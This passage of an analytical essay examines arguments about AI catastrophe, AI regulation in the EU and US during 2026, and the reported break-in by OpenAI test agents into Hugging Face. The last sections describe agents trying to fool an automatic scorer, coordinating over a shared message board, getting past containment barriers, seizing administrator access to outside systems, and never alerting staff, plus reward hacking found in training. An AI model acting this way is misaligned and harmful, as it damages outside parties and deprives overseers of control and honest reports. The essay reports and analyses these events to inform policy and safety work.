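| **I**nsecurity | Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids; small laboratories design deadlier germs; people can't tell forged messages from real ones |
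| **S**urveillance and erosion of **T**rust | Constant monitoring makes people censor themselves, and democratic institutions lose their confidence |
| **E**conomic destabilisation | Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth |
| **R**ights infringement | Privacy has almost gone, and AI systems single out some groups for unfair suspicion |

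These threats reinforce each other. For example, when governments increase surveillance, they provoke resistance and then respond with more surveillance. The threats also make crises harder to handle, because a population that can't agree on what is true will find it hard to follow emergency advice, and countries in rival economic blocs will be slow to help each other.

The scenario begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts lead to a financial crash because automated trading has already made markets unstable. Riots follow, and old disinformation turns groups against each other. Previously minor errors in AI systems spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate with each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

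In terms of the earlier calculation, the slow part of the hypothesis is a rise in *R*, and the sudden part is an ordinary cascade in a society where *R* has become too high. The hypothesis is more plausible than it first appears because this explains how a gradual process could end abruptly. It also doesn't require a superintelligence or a machine with its own goals, so most of Pinker's objections to the takeover scenario don't apply to it.

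Kasirzadeh's example is less convincing than the general idea. She argues that in a fragile enough world even a modest shock could set off the collapse, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents is an enormous shock. It would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too, so we can't tell from the story how much the years of manipulation and surveillance contributed. She also doesn't say who carries out the attack or why. If the attacker is a hostile state, the scenario partly describes a war, and better cyber defences might do more to prevent it than action on the other threats.

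### Resistance and repair

Social harm accumulates only if people fail to repair it, unlike carbon dioxide, which accumulates because nature removes it very slowly. Suppose, again as an illustration, that AI does 5 units of damage to a country's institutions each year, and that the country repairs a tenth of all existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 units, when yearly repairs equal new harm. If the country repairs only a twentieth each year, the damage levels off at 100. It grows without limit only if the yearly harm keeps increasing or the capacity for repair keeps shrinking.

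Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this sort of correction. He objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that increases the danger. In his view, they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He considers this unlikely because people interpret what a new technology is doing to them, organise, and fight over it.

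His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in strikes by Hollywood writers, hunger strikes against AI companies, and attempts to corrupt AI training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

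He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, which may soften the effects of job losses, while the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI whenever it chooses. A scenario in which every region declines the same way doesn't account for these differences. If the differences last, they might also limit cascades, since fewer systems elsewhere would be identical to the ones that failed.

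Jedlička calls an extreme form of this reaction the *social singularity*, a sudden change in society caused by people's expectation of extremely powerful AI. This change may happen before such AI exists. The expectation could even prove wrong because of the fear it creates, if that fear leads to laws or unrest strong enough to prevent anyone from building the AI.

The criticism identifies a gap but slightly overstates what Kasirzadeh left out. Her scenario includes protests, riots and wars, and she allows for partial recoveries, but no resistance succeeds. She treats conflict almost entirely as another source of damage, although some conflicts have ended in better laws. Kulveit and colleagues also consider resistance briefly, and expect automated security forces to make revolt much less effective.

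Resistance also does not necessarily repair the damage. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people in power for decades. A panic can also cause the disaster people fear, as when customers who expect a bank to fail all withdraw their money and ruin it. If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but a violent one is still quite possible. He concedes this, and accepts that a takeover attempt or a permanent loss of control could still happen. He also allows that the gradual scenarios might play out for a long time before any revolt interrupted them.

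The choice between Jedlička's view and Kasirzadeh's depends on whether AI damages the usual means of repair (courts, elections, journalism and trade unions) faster than people use them. The threats Kasirzadeh describes would weaken several of these. Jedlička's view would be supported if people still found out about AI harms and forced changes within a few years, and Kasirzadeh's if the same harms kept returning and each attempt at reform achieved less than the one before.

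### From a large accident to a permanent collapse

A historical objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than any earlier one, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide. But it is poor evidence for a collapse without recovery, since governments kept working and the economy revived. To get from a severe accident to an existential catastrophe, several further things would have to happen:

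1. The failure reaches most of the world. Most power grids have no link to grids on other continents, so this would probably take a coordinated attack or a fault in software that they share.
2. It lasts longer than people's supplies of food, fuel, medicine and spare parts.
3. No region remains well enough to send help.
4. The survivors, or their descendants, can never rebuild.

The Flash Crash supports only a small part of the first step, because it spread between closely linked markets within one country and ended in less than half an hour. Kasirzadeh's story includes something close to the third step, since each country is busy with its own crisis, but it does not specify how long the failure lasts or whether supplies run out. The fourth step is the hardest to defend, because European society recovered after the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of its people, although that was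 a society of farmers who could feed themselves without electricity.

A collapse would also remove part of its own cause, because AI systems need power stations, data centres and working networks, and blackouts across three continents would shut most of them down. People would lose services they depended on, and cognitive debt would make this worse, since few might remember how to manage without AI. But AI would no longer be doing much new damage while they rebuilt. A permanent loss of control seems easier to imagine if the machines keep running. The accumulative hypothesis might therefore be more convincing if it ended in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, rather than in a general breakdown.

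Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers have yet to build mathematical models of how these harms feed into each other, or to test such models against historical data and experiments. Nobody knows which early signs would show that a society was close to losing its ability to correct itself. Chin finds the same weakness in warnings about AI generally, which rarely set out concrete steps by which present systems could come to threaten humanity. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

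A national catastrophe requires much less. If one country's hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the same few AI suppliers, a fault lasting several weeks could kill many people, even if neighbouring countries were unharmed and the country fully recovered within a few years. Regulators could begin to measure this risk now by finding out which essential services share a supplier and how long each could keep going without it.

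## Deployment without binding rules

A regulator can find out which hospitals and banks share an AI supplier only if it has the authority to ask. People who share the complexity concern think that governments have given regulators too little authority over AI, and that competition makes this dangerous. Their argument has three premises:

1. Competition rewards the company that releases a product first.
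2. Much of the harm from a faulty release falls on people outside the company.
3. No enforceable duty makes every company take the same care.

*Conclusion:* a careful company loses ground to its rivals, so companies release AI before they have tested it well enough.

The argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious or even unusually reckless. Dario Amodei, who runs one of the competing companies, has called the situation "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", according to Random Lengths News.

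### Two firms deciding when to release

Suppose two firms have each finished a new model, and each can release it now or test it for another six months. The table shows their profits in invented units, with Firm A's first.

| | Firm B tests | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **Firm A releases now** | 9, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A earns 6 by testing and 9 by releasing. If B releases, A earns 1 by testing and 4 by releasing. Either way, A earns 3 units more by releasing now, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and earn 4, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

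These figures exclude harm to outsiders. If each untested release does 5 units of such harm on average, profits minus harm are 12 when both firms test and −2 when both release without testing.

Now suppose that a regulator fines a firm 10 units for an untested release and catches 40 per cent of offenders. The expected fine is 4, which lowers the payoff from an untested release from 9 to 5 if the other firm tests, and from 4 to 0 if it doesn't. Testing is now the better choice in both cases, so both firms test, neither pays a fine, and each earns 6. Both are better off than they would be without the threat of a fine, so a company could sincerely want a law that binds it. A request for regulation is therefore not by itself evidence of regulatory capture.

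The fine deters firms only if it is likely enough to be enforced. If the regulator catches only 20 per cent of offenders, the expected fine is 2 units, less than the 3 a firm gains by releasing early, so both firms go back to releasing untested models.

A voluntary promise can also work if the firms expect to compete again. Suppose each firm keeps testing until the other breaks the agreement, then stops for good. A firm that breaks it gains 3 units now and loses 2 in every later round. With these numbers, a firm does at least as well by keeping the promise if the chance of another round is always at least 60 per cent. This works only if each firm can see what the other does and neither believes that the next model will decide the race. People who expect an intelligence explosion believe something close to that, so voluntary restraint may be hardest for the companies most worried about one.

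An early release doesn't always benefit a company, although the game is based on that assumption. Visible faults in the Gemini image generator, for example, embarrassed Google. The dilemma is more serious when customers don't notice the harm or don't suffer it themselves.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced the policy that contained this promise. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The game would lead us to expect this, because a company that pauses may lose the market to its rivals unless it is far ahead of them.

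However, companies have also held back without a law requiring it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising a slowdown and halted the training of its most advanced models. This counts against a strict version of the argument, that neither company would ever move first. But both companies acted under intense public attention, after disclosing that their agents had broken into outside systems. Nothing prevents them from resuming when attention moves elsewhere, just as Anthropic was free to change its policy in February.

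A private agreement to slow down may also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A testing law that applied to every company would make such an agreement unnecessary.

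### Unreliable AI in critical roles

The race would be dangerous even if superintelligence were impossible. Nolan Higdon, a media scholar writing in Random Lengths News, calls the fear of a takeover "far too friendly to AI". He argues that today's systems aren't intelligent, and that the danger comes from people putting them in charge of things that intelligent people used to manage.

In one of his examples, a con artist told a woman that he played football for the San Francisco 49ers. She checked with a search engine, and its AI confirmed the story because the con artist had spread it all over the internet. The mistake cost her money. A hospital or an army could make the same kind of mistake by trusting an answer that sounds right because it matches the available text, and people could die.

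Some of Higdon's other evidence is weak. He cites no source for his claims that AI summaries are wrong about half the time and that a US missile strike that killed more than 100 girls at an Iranian school is "widely believed" to have come from an AI error. His insistence that AI is "deeply stupid" also weakens his conclusion. People check or stop using a system that is wrong half the time, but they are more likely to stop checking one that is wrong once in a thousand cases. If that system handled 100,000 prescriptions a day, it would still make 100 mistakes.

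He is more persuasive on whether legislators know enough to regulate AI. He argues that if the engineers who build these systems don't understand them either, ignorance is a poor reason for Congress to leave the matter to them. A legislature can require a hospital to keep a working alternative to an AI system without knowing how the system works.

### What European law requires

The European Union regulates AI through its AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The dates below come mainly from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The percentages refer to a company's worldwide yearly turnover.

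| What the law covers | Who checks | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulative AI, social scoring and some other practices | National authorities and the AI Office | €35 million or 7% | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | National authorities and the AI Office | €35 million or 7% | 2 December 2026 |
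| Duties for high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit, policing and critical infrastructure | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2028 |

Companies that provide general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Losing that market could cost a large company much more than a fine.

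Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

Whether the penalties are credible depends partly on staff. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a unit that small catches a quarter of serious breaches, a fine of 3 per cent of turnover has an expected cost of 0.75 per cent of turnover, and a successful early release may well be worth more. The detection rate is a guess, but the calculation shows why a large maximum fine isn't enough to deter breaches.

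The postponed duties matter most to the complexity concern because they cover many of the uses in which a failure could kill people. A program that detects sepsis would probably count as a medical device, so the AI Act's duties for it would not start until August 2028, though existing law on medical devices already applies. The EU postponed these duties because technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up their authorities. It chose fixed dates, so further delays to the standards won't automatically postpone the duties again.

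The transition may even encourage companies to launch doubtful products before December 2027. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start will generally fall under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The strength of this incentive will depend on whether regulators treat an update to the underlying model as a significant change.

### What American law requires

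The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system in which the government reviews the most advanced models before release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House had kept the review framework secret and that smaller companies were unhappy about it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it in writing legislation.

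On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. They will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it too.
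4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the findings and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no federal requirement, penalty or certification, and puts no agency in charge of compliance. The accord says only that turning its promises into law may make sense "over time".

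The accord promises an outside audit, but Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that nobody has defined who may carry out the audits or what makes an auditor independent. An auditor could assess controls it had helped design, or accept a contract that excluded the most serious risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the one-page accord.

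The accord might still have some indirect legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can punish companies that deceive the public, and it might treat a broken safety promise as deception. The FTC is already investigating AI companies, and in October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. That month Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

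State law is stricter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow their procedures for assessing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California has since passed laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring.

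New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). It has similar disclosure duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

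These laws are binding, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they do. A company can often comply by publishing a modest safety plan and following it. Fines of a few million dollars are tiny compared with what a leading developer could earn from an early release. The laws may work mainly by giving investigators, journalists and courts evidence they would not otherwise have.

The White House has tried to stop states from going further. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). An executive order from December 2025 created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, and the FTC has proposed a statement that federal law overrides some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency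 Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) stresses that neither the order nor the statement is an act of Congress. Colorado nevertheless replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

Congress may soon change the law. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills, but the Democrats won both houses in November. The most prominent proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. The original text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a revision, outlined on 19 November, that would leave stricter state laws in force. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy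 Roundup* (2026), the revision would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The Democratic majorities are too small to override a presidential veto on their own.

"Unregulated" is therefore too strong even for the United States, where consumer protection and liability law also apply. However, American companies can release a powerful model without first meeting any federal safety standard, and the EU's main duties for critical uses have not yet taken effect.

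### The case against new rules

Many opponents of new rules think existing law is sufficient. Courts have applied negligence and product liability law to many new technologies without anyone having to predict how people would use them. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws could hold AI companies responsible. Liability could solve the two-firm game in the same way as a fine, because a firm will test if it expects to pay more than 3 units in damages for an untested release.

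Legal liability works well for ordinary accidents with an identifiable victim and cause, but much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion takes a 1 per cent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most $1 billion, so even a perfect court would give it too little reason to be careful. Courts also act only after the harm, and a victim may be unable to prove which of several connected systems caused it.

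A second objection is that rules burden small companies more than large ones. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a conference in December that some states require websites to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his warning that small firms may withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. The conflict is real, but it mostly supports having one consistent rule. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions.

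Legislators can protect small firms by setting a threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does. This is harder with models that anyone can download, because a small team may adapt a powerful model that somebody else trained.

*Foreign competition.* Countries can face the same dilemma as the two firms. If the United States made its companies wait and China didn't, Chinese companies might overtake them, and the world would be no safer. This objection is strongest against long pauses and much weaker against incident reports, which take little time. Safety rules are also only one influence on the race. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report in their November roundup that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, though none had yet shipped. Those approvals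 are hard to reconcile with the view that the race is too close for America to impose even modest safety duties.

Some critics fear that legislators are regulating harms they have only imagined. The law professor Eric Goldman contrasts today's AI rules with the lighter treatment of the internet in the 1990s. *The negative feedback loop that could ‘doom’ AI* lists his explanations for the difference, which include decades of frightening films about AI and large companies that may welcome regulation because it protects them. He argues that early rules will restrict uses nobody has thought of yet. This argument has some merit, because a ban on training models above a certain size would prevent good uses along with bad ones, and nobody would know what those good uses would have been.

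However, the case for most of the laws now in force doesn't depend on an AI takeover. Rules on documenting models and reporting incidents would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. The Persuasion article that ridicules doom scenarios also calls for independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems, under government standards that keep compliance costs low. Arc Digital goes further and suggests that apocalyptic fantasies are a useful distraction for people who oppose proven methods of regulating disruptive technology. Many people who reject the doom scenario still want rules, so Goldman's objection is best directed at particular bills.

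### Harms that no single audit would find

Even a strict, well-enforced law could miss the harm that people worried about complexity fear most. Legislators usually sort AI systems by risk and impose heavier duties on the riskier ones. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that this works only for *linear* risks, which regulators can list in advance, trace to a cause and reduce with a predictable remedy. *Emergent* harm comes from interactions among systems, companies and users, each of which may look harmless on its own.

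He imagines a regulator that wants to prevent discrimination in hiring and requires strict audits of any high-risk system. Companies respond by splitting one system into parts that each fall below the legal threshold, such as a program that filters applicants, another that ranks them, and a person who relies on both. The companies comply on paper, but the discrimination continues and is harder to find. Smaller firms that can't afford to do this leave the market.

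This could happen even if someone audited every part. Suppose an audit passes any stage at which women succeed at least 80 per cent as often as men. If 60 per cent of men and 51 per cent of women get through each of three stages, the ratio at each stage is 85 per cent, so every stage passes. But of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, about 216 men and 133 women get through all three, and the overall ratio is only 61 per cent.

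In this case a regulator could catch the harm quite easily by requiring the employer to audit the final result. European officials seem to have anticipated the trick. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) says the Commission's draft guidance considers how much a system actually influences a decision, and that a company can't necessarily escape the high-risk category by having a person formally make the choice. Paz therefore goes too far when he calls risk-based approaches "structurally incapable" of managing emergent harm. He says that people have repeatedly observed this pattern, but he offers no data and doesn't name a case.

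His criticism is stronger when the parts belong to different organisations. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A thousand smaller failures with a shared cause could do more harm and fall outside the definition. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider, because it includes harm that can spread through the chain of companies that build on a model. But the duty falls on the model's provider, which may not know which hospitals use the model or what other software they have connected to it.

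The White House accord has the same gap, since each company promises to check its own models. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Gary Barlet of the cybersecurity company Illumio makes a similar criticism and says government agencies should know where they use AI, what it can access, and how they would contain a failure. Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure adds that auditors need records of how a model changed and what it did after deployment. He recommends keeping protected copies, because an attacker who alters the records could destroy the system and the evidence. Both men's companies sell products for these purposes, but anyone investigating a cascade would need such records.

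Paz proposes that regulators map who makes which decisions, simulate a rule before adopting it, monitor results across the whole system, and revise the rule as they learn. The mapping and monitoring seem practical. After the Flash Crash, US regulators could reconstruct events almost second by second because exchanges keep detailed records. The regulators also introduced trading pauses, which can stop a fall whatever its cause. Doing the same for AI would mean shared records of incidents, a register of essential services and their suppliers, and someone with the power to order a halt. Leadership Now Project, a business group, has asked Congress for mandatory incident reporting and authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The simulations are less promising for now, because nobody has good data on how companies and AI agents would respond to a new rule.

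Frequent revision also has a drawback that Paz doesn't consider. In the two-firm game, a firm tests only if it expects the penalty to still apply when the regulator catches it. If firms think the rule will soon change, they may risk releasing now without testing. The EU's postponement has already favoured some firms that waited, because companies that spent money preparing for the original high-risk deadline gained little over them. Regulators could reduce this problem by revising only the technical tests and keeping the basic duties fixed, such as recording what a system does, reporting failures and maintaining a fallback.

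## How each side reads the AI agent break-ins of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they left behind tens of thousands of messages and long transcripts of their work. Even with these records, people disagree about what the failure means. Some see an early version of a takeover. Others see a badly run test that has nothing to do with extinction, or a company that had lost track of its own agents.

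Most of the facts come from two accounts published on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second describes what three outside researchers found in about 1,300 transcripts during six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. OpenAI did not pay them.

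### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent had to obtain a secret code from a program by using one particular weakness, and its instructions counted any other route as failure. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

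Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they could leave each other messages on an internal service that supplied them with software. On 8 July one of them posted a request for help. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

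Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they believed that a scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. (Saying that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something means only that it wrote as much in its chain of thought.) They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not use a scorer that read the agents' records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

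Between 11 and 13 July, the agents gained administrator-level control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private data and code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

The investigation has some weaknesses. OpenAI chose the period, agreed to the questions, and could remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues also left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because there was far too much material to read. They caught it making mistakes and often adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of motives are therefore less certain than the order of events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face also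 reconstructed.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI did not discover the attack while it was happening, although it had several earlier warnings.

| Date | What people saw and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to agents exchanging messages during an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
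| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service; OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents again |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies connect their investigations |
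| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' part in the attack |

In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response either did not know the message board existed or did not grasp its importance, even though other staff had already seen it. Luck may also have limited the damage. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process stopped them, but they don't know which. The shutdown was probably not a response to the attack, since OpenAI learned that its agents were involved only eight days later.

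OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that judgement.

### The Medicare portal and other cases

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI told the Australian government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to Medicare's public inbox. The government says it has no evidence that the agent reached anyone's health records. The case shows how long a system's owner may have to wait for an AI company to explain what happened, but it adds no evidence of coordination, because Korman describes a single agent.

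California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of agents during testing on more than 80 occasions, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about all of them but had made only 27 public. Not all of them were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an October article in Fortune, puts the number of such incidents across the leading laboratories at over 100. If California is right, the public had heard of at most about a third of OpenAI's cases. The Hugging Face case may not be typical, because OpenAI itself calls it the most severe it has found.

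### Goals beyond the instructions

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. People who fear a takeover can find parts of their argument in it.

OpenAI's findings support the first step of that argument, that goals are hard to specify. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It got the original anyway, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs behind the research model. Financiarul describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers.

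The behaviour also looks somewhat like instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a general interest in credentials or shared systems, which would help with almost any task. They also kept going after writing that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a person and that none did so.

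Nobody planned the coordination. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that originated with it. The coordination had precedents in training. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some agents had also earned rewards during training after improvising their own channels.

The agents' restraint is harder to reconcile with the takeover reading. They aimed their deception almost entirely at the automatic scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first obeyed. After Hugging Face revoked their access, some agents noted the fact and waited, which a system determined to keep its power would not do.

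The agents also showed only weak self-preservation. The one that received the message about "permadeath" believed it had already disqualified itself by seeing its code too early, so it had little left to lose. Others risked their own success to gather information for the group. Those risks are compatible with instrumental convergence if the agents had adopted the group's success as a goal, but an explanation that covers both self-preservation and self-sacrifice is hard to test.

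The takeover scenario never depended on malice, but some people are reassured that the agent showed none. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that it "wasn't trying to break things" and was rather cautious (Fortune, 2026).

### A badly run test

Kaplan denies that the agents broke out of anything. In his conversation with Mounk, he calls the episode a total failure of the test environment, blames "incompetence and negligence", and accuses the people responsible of distracting from their own mistakes. OpenAI had turned off its safety controls, which he compares to cutting a car's brake line to see what will happen. He thinks this is reasonable in a test, but that nobody should be amazed when the car crashes. He also objects to images of a thousand hackers joining forces. In his account, OpenAI ran one program many times at once because this was quicker than giving it the problems one by one.

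Much of the evidence fits this account. OpenAI unintentionally set impossible tasks and let the agents share a service they could misuse. In its later experiments, a model was more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it had the instructions and software that customers use. Kaplan is also right that nothing in the incident leads to extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of Hugging Face's customers lost nothing.

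His explanation is weaker on why the agents attacked at all. OpenAI had removed the filters against hacking, but it had left barriers between the agents and the internet, and the agents got past them partly through previously unknown flaws. Poor containment explains why the attack succeeded, but to explain why the agents looked for a way past those barriers, we also have to look at how OpenAI trained them.

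The point about one program is mostly correct, though there were two models. The actions of 700 agents shouldn't be counted as 700 independent decisions. But if the copies share a flaw, an argument that persuades one of them to join an attack may persuade hundreds. Reducing the rate of incidents per agent by a factor of 100 also isn't enough if companies deploy 100 times as many agents, because the expected number of incidents would stay the same.

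The neuroscientist Anil Seth shares Kaplan's dislike of human terms for software. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes his concern that such language could "distract attention from the lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols". (A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely.) The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose essay Seth was criticising, replied that human terms seemed natural to anyone who read the agents' messages. Both can be right, because "the agents conspired" may be the shortest accurate description of the messages and still lead a reader to blame the software for a decision that OpenAI's staff made on 27 June.

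### Too many agents and too little monitoring

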